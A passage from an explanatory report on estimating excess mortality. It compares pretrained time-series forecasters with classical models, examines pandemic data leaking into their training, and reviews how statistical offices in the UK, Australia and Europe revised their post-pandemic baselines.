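where θ stands for the network's weights. In SARIMA the analyst estimates the coefficients from the deaths themselves. Here θ is the same for every series, and the deaths serve only as input. *Statistical vs. Deep Learning Models for Estimating Substance Overdose Excess Mortality* suggests that such models could help places with little data of their own.

### From past deaths to a projection

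Chronos, from Amazon, rescales the past values, sorts each into one of a fixed set of bins, and treats the bins like words in a sentence. It predicts the next bin, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Running this many times produces a range of possible futures, and their spread gives a prediction interval. Google's TimesFM groups neighbouring values into blocks and predicts a whole block at once, feeding its own output back in when the forecast is longer than a block. Moirai, from Salesforce, also works on blocks and produces a probability distribution. Nixtla trained TimeGPT on more than 100 billion data points and offers it through an online service.

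Rescaling lets one network handle deaths, degrees and megawatts. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, describe how Chronos-2, a later version of Chronos, does it. The model subtracts the mean of the input window from every value and divides by the standard deviation, forecasts in these units, and then converts back. If a country's monthly deaths average 6,000 with a standard deviation of 400, a month with 6,600 deaths enters as 1.5, and an output of 0.5 means 6,200 deaths. It follows that for any positive a and any b,

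f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b

Multiplying every past value by a multiplies the forecast by a, and adding b to every past value adds b to the forecast. Bishi and colleagues confirmed this on the released versions of Chronos-2 and TimesFM.

A pretrained forecaster leaves the analyst almost nothing to estimate, which is an advantage with only 48 to 120 months of data. But a series that short still can't settle some choices, such as whether to assume a rise will continue. An analyst using ARIMA makes that choice by deciding whether to include a constant. In a pretrained forecaster, it depends on how often series of a similar shape kept rising in the training collection, which the analyst cannot look up.

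### Short monthly series

Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, compared six pretrained models with four classical methods on 30 datasets. The classical methods were ARIMA, exponential smoothing, a repeat of the last seasonal cycle, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They fitted the classical methods to between 2% and 100% of the available history, for a total of 8,100 runs. The best pretrained model won at every history length on 16 datasets, while a classical method caught up at some point on the other 14.

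Most of the 16 datasets are hourly, daily or weekly. Only five of the 30 are monthly, and with the full history a classical method had the smaller error on all five. The errors in the table are relative to the average error, on the fitting data, of repeating the value from the same month of the previous year.

| Monthly series | Months for fitting | Best pretrained model | Best classical method |
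|---|---|---|---|
| M4 competition data | 46 | 0.357 | 0.351 (ARIMA) |
| M3 competition data | 49 | 2.061 | 0.602 (ARIMA) |
| Hospital data | 50 | 1.218 | 0.831 (exponential smoothing) |
| Tourism | 145 | 1.364 | 1.108 (last year repeated) |
| Economic indicators | 436 | 0.638 | 0.594 (exponential smoothing) |

The first three series have about as much data as the overdose study had for choosing its models. They are also the weakest evidence, because the test portion of each series is long enough for only one forecast. Three different methods appear in the last column, and an analyst would not have known in advance which one to use. Still, the results do not support treating a pretrained model as the safer choice for 48 monthly observations. A pretrained model was the only option when the history was too short to fit a classical model, which for monthly data meant fewer than 15 months.

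Refitting the pretrained models to the short series mostly made them worse. A method that adjusts only a small set of added weights raised the error by 51% on the M4 series and 23% on the tourism series.

Weekly data may suit these models better. On 579 weeks of influenza-like illness data, the best pretrained model's error was 36% smaller than the best classical method's.

### Tests on death rates

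*Zero-Shot Forecasting Mortality Rates* (Petnehazi, Gall and colleagues, 2025) tested Chronos and TimesFM on annual death rates at each age from 0 to 110 and over, using 50 data files from the Human Mortality Database. Some of the files cover parts of the same country. Each model projected the last 5, 10 or 20 years of each file. The table gives the median percentage error over all ages and files. Lee–Carter is a standard demographic model that splits death rates into an age pattern and a trend over time. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts each year's rate from the previous 16 years.

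| Model | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest trained on death rates | 7.7 | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| Chronos (46 million weights) | 7.8 | 12.6 | 22.9 |
| The same, refitted to death rates | 9.9 | 12.1 | 14.7 |
| ARIMA | 11.4 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| TimesFM | 11.4 | 15.5 | 23.8 |
| Lee–Carter | 14.1 | 16.5 | 20.5 |

Over five years, Chronos clearly beat ARIMA and nearly matched the random forest, which was trained on death rates from all the countries. Over 20 years, Chronos did worse than ARIMA. TimesFM never beat ARIMA by a meaningful margin.

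For a mortality baseline, these scores have two problems. First, they weight every age equally, so an error at age 10, where very few people die, matters as much as one at age 85. ARIMA made its large errors at young ages and was comparable to the better models at older ages, where most deaths occur. Second, 37 of the 50 files end in 2020 or later. For the United States, the five test years are 2018 to 2022, three of them pandemic years, so a model could score well partly by projecting too many deaths for a baseline. Petnehazi and colleagues tested only on the last available period and note that earlier ones might have given different results.

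### When the series does not resemble the training data

Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested how much pretrained models depend on familiar patterns. TimesFM's average error over 128 steps was 0.13 on artificial series made of regular, aligned waves and 1.13 on waves with unrelated frequencies. They then tested models on two years of daily electricity consumption from a single home, which no model could have seen. A network with fewer than 50,000 weights, trained from scratch on that home's data, had an error of 4.28, against 4.49 for a refitted TimesFM with over 500 million. The difference is small and comes from one household, but the much larger model did no better despite its pretraining.

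All-cause deaths, with their regular winter peaks, probably resemble the series these models were trained on. Overdose deaths have weak seasonality and a curved trend, which is a known weakness of these models. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on simple artificial patterns whose continuation is obvious. All three models' forecasts tended to drift back towards the past average and to flatten exponential growth. Refitting Chronos-2 to exponential series alone cut several of its error measures by more than half, but refitting it to all the patterns together brought only small gains.

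The resulting error in a baseline could be large. In the earlier example, where a country's monthly deaths rise by 240 each year, deaths average 6,000 a month in the last year before the pandemic but 5,520 over the whole five-year window. A projection that fell back to the window's average would give 264,960 deaths over four years, when 316,800 people would die without any pandemic. The analyst would report 51,840 false excess deaths. A complete fallback to the average is the extreme case, and Chronos-2 continued straight lines well, so the danger is greater for overdose deaths than for the slow rise in deaths from all causes.

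### Recovering from a break and ignoring it

Most published tests of pretrained models "under structural breaks" measure how fast the models adapt to the new level after a break. Adapting as fast as possible is the right goal for ordinary forecasting, but a no-shock baseline should not adapt at all.

In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) forecast the annual growth of New Zealand's economy and three of its sectors from 1999 to 2024. They forecast one quarter ahead each time, then added the new quarter's data to the input. The table shows the average error for goods-producing industries, in percentage points of growth.

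| Model | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1.13 | 8.73 | 4.71 |
| TimeGPT | 1.02 | 9.50 | 3.85 |
| Moirai (medium size) | 0.30 | 2.73 | 0.57 |

Moirai had by far the smallest error during the pandemic, and its error returned almost to normal afterwards, while ARIMA's stayed at four times its earlier level. TimeGPT did about as badly as ARIMA, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the result. Moirai was also much more accurate in the calm years, which could mean that it is better at this task or that its training data included these series. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been trained on them.

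If an analyst used Moirai in the same way for deaths, its quick recovery would be a fault. The input would include pandemic months, creating the feedback trap in which they raise the projection and hide excess deaths. Suppose a pandemic raises deaths by 10% in every month, and the input window contains only such months. By the rescaling formula, f(1.1x) = 1.1 f(x), so the projection is also exactly 10% higher and the estimated excess is zero.

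Bishi and colleagues' stress test shows the same behaviour in road traffic. They tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM, unchanged, under nine shifts in three datasets, such as from weekdays to weekends or from rush hour to quiet hours. In seven of the nine, the errors stayed about the same or fell, even where traffic levels had changed greatly. The clearest failure was on weekends in San Diego, where the level had changed least but the daily pattern was different. Chronos-2's error rose by 29% and TimesFM's by 8%, and a historical average beat both. An attempt to adapt Chronos-2 to the new pattern as it went along increased its error further. The models therefore handled changes in level much better than changes in the daily pattern.

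An analyst can keep the pandemic out of the input by ending the window in December 2019 and forecasting all 48 months at once, which is within the 64 steps that the original Chronos models were built to predict. The projection then depends on how well the model continues an ordinary series over several years. The traffic forecasts reached at most three hours ahead and the economic ones a single quarter, so neither test measures this. The five-year test on death rates comes closer to measuring it, although it includes pandemic years.

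### The pandemic in the training data

Even if its input ends in 2019, a pretrained model may have been trained on data from the pandemic. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct leakage, when the training data include the series to be forecast, from indirect leakage, when they include related series from the same period. In the paper's example, a model trained on the German share index through the crash of early 2020 can reproduce the crash when forecasting the American index for the same months, even though it was never trained on that index.

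Deaths could leak in the same way. If the training data include weekly deaths in Italy and Spain up to 2022, they contain windows ending in December 2019 that were followed by a steep rise. A window of French deaths ending that month looks much like them. If the model projects even part of that rise for France, the baseline is too high and the excess too small. A contaminated model would also score best in a test on 2020 to 2023, since its projection would be closest to the registered deaths. Backtests on earlier years can be contaminated too, because a model released in 2024 may have been trained on the deaths of 2015 to 2019 that it is supposed to predict.

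One such series, a daily count of COVID-19 deaths, is among the 30 public benchmark datasets that Jerome and Simon used. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained models and found that only 6% of 401 datasets had never been used to train any model. The proposal in the overdose comparison to train such models on many epidemiological series would make the problem worse, because the pandemic disturbed those series more than almost any others.

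Nobody has measured how far contamination shifts a mortality baseline, and the evidence from other fields is mixed. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared 299 stretches of daily rainfall that were in Chronos's training files with 300 from nearby gauges that were not. Training on a gauge's record improved Chronos's score by at most 5% to 6%, and perhaps not at all. When they planted exact copies of series in the training data, most models had to train on a copy 8 to 80 times before they forecast it noticeably better. By comparison, Chronos's original training had used each day of rain about once.

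That is reassuring for rainfall. But one gauge's rain on one day is a single event, whereas the spring of 2020 produced a similar pattern in thousands of series, so a model may have been trained on that pattern far more than 80 times. Even shifting the baseline by a few per cent could matter when the excess is small. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Meyer and colleagues in which training a small network on related series from the same period changed its error by about 12% on average.

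Later training data do not always make forecasts more accurate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, used versions of Chronos and TimesFM that other researchers had trained from scratch on share returns, with a separate version for each yearly cutoff. They compared forecasts of the same months, made from the same past returns, by a version whose training data stopped before the forecast and by versions trained on later data. For the American market, the later versions were less accurate in 18 of 20 comparisons. In one model, moving the cutoff forward by one year, past the date of the forecast, reversed the predicted direction of the market in 28% of months. In a mortality study, the analyst would see that the baseline had changed but could not tell whether it had become better or worse.

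### Keeping the pandemic out of the weights

The surest remedy is to train the model only on data from before the shock. For a pandemic baseline, every series in the training collection would have to stop by December 2019, even those unrelated to health, because the pandemic also changed traffic, sales and electricity use. A fair backtest also needs earlier cutoffs, so that the model predicting 2015 is trained on nothing after 2014. Developers have produced such yearly versions of the share-return models, but so far only for financial data. A model trained entirely on artificial series would also be safe, provided its designers did not add pandemic-like shocks to them.

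Checking an existing model for leakage is harder. Petnehazi and colleagues relied on the documentation for Chronos and TimesFM, which lists no death rates among the training data. That makes direct leakage unlikely but doesn't rule out indirect leakage. Yang and colleagues went further and compared their rainfall records with Chronos's released training files value by value. This check is possible only when a developer publishes the files. Bishi and colleagues note that the training data of Chronos-2 and of the TimesFM version they tested are not public.

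An analyst without the training files can look for signs in the model's behaviour that it has already seen a dataset. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, briefly refit the model to that dataset, reasoning that a model which has already seen the data will improve faster while its weights move less. Finding no such signs is only weak evidence that the model has not seen the data. When Yang and colleagues tried a weight-movement test, it detected the copies they had planted but not the rainfall records they knew were in the training files.

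Another check is to compare accuracy before and after the model's release. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) splits its share-price results at the date when each model's weights last changed, because an advantage from leaked data should shrink after it. Deaths registered after a release in 2024 or later are certainly new to the model, but they belong to the pandemic's aftermath, so a change in accuracy may have other causes than leakage. Yang and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with rainfall. The years after the release were easier to forecast for reasons unrelated to leakage, and the difference was about twice the size of the effect they were trying to measure.

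## How long after the shock begins does a pre-shock baseline remain usable?

A baseline fitted to deaths up to December 2019 must now be projected almost seven years ahead. Bryant, Dunstan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating COVID-19 excess mortality during and after the pandemic*, say that existing methods of projecting expected deaths are unreliable beyond one to two years. That is too short to measure the pandemic's full effect, which requires adding up excess deaths until mortality returns to normal.

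Much of the problem comes from the slope. Most baselines continue a straight line fitted to about five years of data. If deaths without the shock would have grown half a percentage point a year faster than the line assumes, the baseline is 0.5% too low in the first year and about 3% too low in the sixth. In the example country, with 72,000 deaths a year, this error adds 360 false excess deaths in the first year, 2,160 in the sixth, and 7,560 over all six years.

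### A model built for six years

Bryant and colleagues built their model to project New Zealand's deaths for the 71 months from February 2020 to December 2025. They fitted it to 22 years of monthly deaths by age and sex. Death rates rarely change at the same pace for two decades, so a straight line would fit these data badly. Their model builds on methods for long-term mortality forecasting and lets both the underlying trend and the death rates for each age and sex shift over time.

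The model is hierarchical, so estimates for groups with few deaths also draw on data from the others. This helps in a small country, where monthly deaths at many ages are close to zero and the published counts may be altered to protect privacy. The model is also Bayesian, which means the analyst starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, such as how quickly the trend can shift, and updates it with the data. The projection is a range of possible futures, and its spread includes uncertainty about the trend itself. The long record matters here because five years of data can hardly show how often a trend changes.

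Bryant and colleagues argue that their estimates are credible because the model captures the key features of the pre-pandemic data. A good fit is weak support for a projection, since Leger and colleagues found that the best-fitting model was seldom the best forecaster. Testing the model's six-year projections against past data would give stronger support. With 22 years of data and at least ten kept for fitting, an analyst could run seven such tests, but at most two would have test periods that don't overlap.

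Bryant and colleagues find that New Zealand had relatively few excess deaths during the pandemic and had returned to its pre-pandemic mortality trend by 2025. The return is modest evidence for the baseline. If an unrelated change had altered the trend after 2019, deaths in 2025 would probably have missed the projection, unless lasting effects of the pandemic cancelled the change. But Bryant and colleagues describe their estimates as subject to considerable uncertainty, and a wide interval is more likely to contain the observed deaths even if the baseline is wrong.

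### Three baselines for the United States in 2025

The US age-standardised death rate per 100,000 was 733.1 in 2015, 728.8 in 2016, 731.9 in 2017, 723.6 in 2018 and 715.2 in 2019, then rose to 835.4 in 2020. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports rates of 722.1 in 2024 and 689.2 in 2025, the lowest ever recorded in the country. The table compares three of these years with three simple baselines.

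| Baseline | Expected rate in 2025 | P-score 2020 | P-score 2024 | P-score 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2015–2019 | 726.5 | +15.0% | −0.6% | −5.1% |
| Straight line through 2015–2019 | 693.7 | +17.0% | +3.5% | −0.7% |
| Straight line through 2017–2019 | 665.1 | +18.2% | +7.2% | +3.6% |

All three baselines show a large excess in 2020, but by 2025 they disagree about whether deaths were above or below expected. With 3,094,593 deaths registered that year, the P-scores correspond to roughly 168,000 fewer deaths than expected, 20,000 fewer, or 108,000 more, depending on the baseline.

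The two lines differ because the rate fell by 4.1 a year over the five-year window and by 8.35 a year over the three-year window, which starts at a small peak. The gap between them is 7 deaths per 100,000 in 2020, but it grows by more than 4 every year and reaches 29 in 2025. Three years is a very short window, but the five-year line is not obviously right either, because five yearly figures are too few to tell whether the faster decline after 2017 would have lasted.

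The standard prediction interval for the five-year line supports the same conclusion. If the yearly deviations from the line are independent, the 95% margin grows from about 2.5% of the baseline in 2020 to 5.0% in 2025. The 2020 excess is almost seven times that year's margin, so the line is precise enough to show it. In 2025 the interval runs from 659 to 728, which includes the registered rate and both of the other baselines, so the line cannot establish whether deaths were above or below expected. Because a large excess remains detectable for longer than a small one, a limit of one or two years is best read as a rule for the moderate excesses that most countries had after the first waves.

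The 2025 rate also uses a new population base. Earlier estimates started from a blend of the 2020 census and other sources, while the latest start from the census count, with some adjustments. If the true population were 1% smaller at every age, about the size of New Zealand's population revisions, the rate would be 696.2, an excess of 0.4% over the five-year line instead of a deficit of 0.7%.

### Japan's excess did not go away

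In Japan, deaths rose along an almost straight line from 2015 to 2019, mainly because the population was ageing. *Persistent excess mortality in post-pandemic Japan* (Kusunoki, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) extends that line beyond 2019. Deaths were slightly below it in 2020, rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, and were still far above it in 2024, when the excess approached 100,000. Total deaths in 2025 were similar to those in 2024, so the excess may have levelled off or shrunk a little as the line kept rising.

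Fitting a line to total deaths can give wrong projections if ageing speeds up, as Kusunoki and colleagues acknowledge. Okada and Nishiura (2025), in *Demographic Analysis of Mortality Changes Associated With the COVID‐19 Pandemic in Japan*, avoid this by projecting death rates at each age from 2000–2019 data. They also find over 100,000 excess deaths in 2022, of which 47,657 were COVID-19 deaths, so ageing alone does not explain that year's excess. In 2020, deaths were below the projection despite 3,466 deaths from COVID-19. Starting the reference period five years before the pandemic instead of twenty made little difference.

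Their model assumes that each year's change in mortality equals the previous year's change plus a random error. An error in one year alters the slope, so it counts once in that year, twice by the next, and so on. With σ as the standard deviation of the yearly errors, the variance of the projection after h years is

σ²(1² + 2² + … + h²) = σ² h(h+1)(2h+1) / 6

This is 14σ² after three years and 91σ² after six, so the margin for 2025 would be about 2.5 times as wide as for 2022. For a random walk it would be only 1.4 times as wide. A model that allows the slope to drift represents the uncertainty over a long horizon more realistically, but its widening margins soon make a moderate excess undetectable. Okada and Nishiura stopped at 2022 and warn that the pre-pandemic trend might have changed even without COVID-19.

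An excess that lasts for years can come from a baseline with the wrong slope, lasting effects of the pandemic, or an unrelated change. The way the excess changes over time helps show whether the slope is wrong. If Japan's baseline had simply been too flat, the excess would have grown by about the same amount every year from 2020 onwards. Instead, Japan had a small deficit, then a jump over two years, then a near-plateau, which looks more like a change of level.

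The shape can't show what caused the change. Kusunoki and colleagues list delayed diagnosis and treatment, reduced access to health care and psychosocial stress among possible factors. They also review studies that link the excess to repeated booster vaccination, but conclude that these associations do not establish causation.

Whether to treat the higher level as a new baseline depends on what the analyst wants to know. To estimate the pandemic's total toll, the analyst has to keep the pre-2020 baseline and accept its widening interval, because deaths from a virus that now returns every year would not have happened without the pandemic. That baseline is of little use for judging whether this winter is unusual if it has been too low by a similar amount for several years, since every ordinary winter would trigger an alarm. Two or three years near the same level are some reason to think a regime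 shift has occurred, but one high year is not, because a severe wave can produce it.

### What to do with the data after the shock

An analyst who wants a more recent baseline has to decide how to treat the pandemic years. The simplest choice is to leave them out and fit a trend through the other years, but the trend can then project a one-time rise in deaths as a continuing increase. Suppose that deaths in the example country were flat until 2019, and that by 2023 they had settled at 200 a month above the old level. A straight line fitted to 2018, 2019, 2023, 2024 and 2025 projects 263 a month above the old level for 2026. If deaths stay where they are, the analyst reports 63 fewer deaths a month than expected, although deaths have not fallen.

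Economists had to choose between leaving out the extreme months and giving them less weight when they re-estimated their forecasting models after March 2020. Many of these models are vector autoregressions, which predict several series, such as employment, output and prices, from past values of all of them. Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri, in *How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression after March 2020* (2022), kept the extreme months but let their random errors be larger. With one lag, the model is

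y(t) = c + B y(t−1) + s(t) ε(t)

Here y(t) is the list of series, c and B are coefficients, and s(t) is 1 in every month before March 2020. March, April and May 2020 each have their own value of s, estimated from the data, and after May s fades back towards 1. Dividing the equation by s(t) shows that a month's squared error counts 1/s(t)² as much as an ordinary month's. A month with s = 10 has a hundredth of the usual weight in estimating the coefficients.

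Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song, in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2021), dropped a few extreme months from the estimation. This is the limiting case of the same formula, with s infinite and the weight zero. Lenza and Primiceri agree that dropping the months can be acceptable for estimating the coefficients, but they object to it for forecasting because the forecasts then greatly understate uncertainty.

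That objection matters less for a no-shock baseline, whose interval should not allow for another pandemic because the baseline describes years without one. Two other difficulties matter more for deaths. First, the larger-variance model assumes that the errors average zero, but a pandemic mostly pushes deaths upwards, so whatever weight the pandemic months keep tends to raise the baseline. Second, both treatments change only the coefficients, so an autoregressive model that takes registered pandemic deaths as inputs is still subject to the feedback trap, however little those months influenced its fitting.

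A more explicit approach is to give the model a variable for the pandemic's strength. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has considered using the share of deaths due to COVID-19, instead of deleting every month above a threshold. The model would then project expected deaths with this share set to zero. But the share gives little information about the influenza deaths that restrictions averted or the deaths that delayed treatment caused.

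An analyst can also restart the baseline, using only data from after the shock. Freitas, Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *Increased Mortality Rates During the 2025 Chikungunya Epidemic in Réunion Island*, compared this with leaving out the shock years when estimating deaths from chikungunya, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. A restarted baseline, which averaged death rates since September 2022 by calendar month, gave 208 excess deaths among people aged 65 and over from March to May 2025. Two regressions on data from 2010 onwards, without 2020 to 2022, gave 202 and 198. The estimates agree well, but the test was easy because deaths in April were 34% above the restarted baseline. That baseline had only two earlier years of data for each calendar month, which would not be enough to detect an excess of 2%.

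If mortality really does return to normal, later data can also improve the baseline for the pandemic years themselves. The analyst then knows an ordinary level at both ends and can interpolate, as Serfling did with the months around an influenza season. For a random walk with ordinary levels known at month 0 and month H, the variance in between is

σ² h(H − h) / H

With σ = 200 and a gap of 72 months, interpolating between the two ends of the gap gives a standard error of about 630 in month 60, compared with 1,550 for a projection from the starting point alone. In month 36 it is about 850 instead of 1,200. The gain depends on the last months being free of any effect of the shock. The New Zealand finding makes that plausible for New Zealand, but in Japan, interpolating up to the 2025 level would include much of the unexplained excess in the baseline.

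### How statistical offices changed their baselines

The choice of baseline became urgent for official statisticians once they had to publish figures for 2023 and later. In England, the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) had used the 2015 to 2019 trend throughout the pandemic. It considers this appropriate for measuring the effect of one event but unsuitable for continuous monitoring, and it switched to a baseline that moves forward every month.

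The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Excess mortality methodology* (2026) now defines expected deaths as those expected where COVID-19 is a persistent cause of death, and calls the old reference period of 2013 to 2019 "too distant" from 2024 and 2025. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has kept its pre-pandemic baseline (*Excess mortality statistics*). EuroMOMO, which monitors deaths in European countries every week, leaves the worst years out of its baseline (*Bulletin, Week 27, 2026*, 2026).

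| Body | Data behind the baseline | Pandemic periods left out |
|---|---|---|
| ONS | Five years, ending one year before the month in question | Six months in which COVID-19 caused at least 15% of deaths |
| OHID | The same five years | The same six months and March 2020 |
| ABS | Seven years, ending the year before | All of 2022, and unusual weeks from 2020 onwards |
| EuroMOMO | Five years | 2020 to 2022 |
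| Eurostat | Average for each month of 2016–2019 | All years from 2020 |

Exclusions differ widely even within England. *Weekly all-cause mortality surveillance* (2026), a government report on current deaths, leaves out the whole period from March 2020 to March 2022. OHID paused its own publication after May 2026 because ONS was using a similar method.

ONS adopted its current method in February 2024. The model estimates death rates by age, sex and region with a linear trend, and new data enter the baseline after a one-year delay, so a new emergency does not affect it immediately. For 2023, the model estimated 10,994 excess deaths in the UK (95% interval 8,719 to 13,269), compared with 31,442 under the previous method, which used a five-year average of death counts.

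The new figure depends heavily on the length of the baseline, according to an options paper by ONS (2024). The excess for 2023 is 15,417 with a six-year baseline and 14,880 with seven years, but −11,386 with four and −17,932 with three. All four estimates lie outside the published interval, which covers only uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. ONS acknowledges that its choice of five years is essentially arbitrary.

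For the first 38 weeks of 2024, the model's estimate of expected deaths in England and Wales was 444,865, slightly more than the number registered in the same weeks of 2020. Registered deaths in 2024 were 32,114 below the estimate, the lowest excess for those weeks since the series began in 2011. ONS attributes the high estimate to the swing from unusually low mortality in 2019 to high mortality in 2020 to 2022, which the model fits as a strong upward trend. ONS is somewhat reassured by the low age-standardised death rate in 2024, which was comparable to the rate in 2019, when the excess was also strongly negative.

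ONS considered carrying forward the mortality level at the end of the baseline instead of projecting the trend. The excess would then measure how mortality has changed since the previous year. This has an advantage for public health, because a steady rise in death rates would show up as excess deaths. A projected trend includes the rise in the next year's expected deaths, so the excess stays near zero while the population's health declines.

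A longer baseline would reduce the influence of the pandemic years but keep them in the model for longer. ONS warned against choosing the baseline's length by looking at the estimates it produces. In the ONS article *Excess deaths*, Nafilyan (2025) reports that the office did not plan to lengthen the baseline and was working on better uncertainty estimates, finer age groups and an adjustment for public holidays.

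ABS let the estimates influence its settings. It left out 2022 because including that year produced an "unrealistically elevated" expectation for 2023. It kept 2020 because that year's low mortality did not have an implausible effect. For the remaining pandemic years, ABS works forward one year at a time. It projects 2020 from 2013–2019, removes the weeks in which an age group's deaths fell outside the 95% interval, uses the remaining weeks to help project 2021, and repeats the procedure. Each projection reaches twelve months ahead, except the one for 2023, which uses data only up to 2021.

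This removes sharp waves well, but a gradual rise that stays inside the interval each year becomes part of the baseline. It also removes some weeks that were unusual only by chance, which makes normal variation look smaller than it is. The result is a deficit of 1.7% in 2024 and 2.0% in 2025, according to ABS's *Excess mortality, January 2024 - December 2025* (2026). Neither figure shows that Australia had fewer deaths than it would have had without COVID-19, and ABS states that they can't be compared with its estimates for 2020 to 2023.

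Under the 2024 rules, the ONS's moving baseline for December 2026 covers January 2021 to December 2025, so it contains no pre-pandemic months. EuroMOMO's data will be entirely post-pandemic from 2028. Until then, its five usable years include data up to eight years old. EuroMOMO explains that it estimates the baseline from spring and autumn weeks because influenza and heat waves are less likely to raise deaths then.

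Eurostat's fixed average has the opposite problem. Euronews (2025) reported from Eurostat's figures that EU deaths in November 2024 were 5.0% above the 2016–2019 average, whereas EuroMOMO had found mortality across its European countries back at expected levels by spring 2023. The two cover different countries and months, but the difference may also arise because the average has no trend. Its midpoint was almost seven years before November 2024, so if deaths grew by 0.7% a year, for instance because the population was ageing, that growth alone would produce an excess of about 5%.
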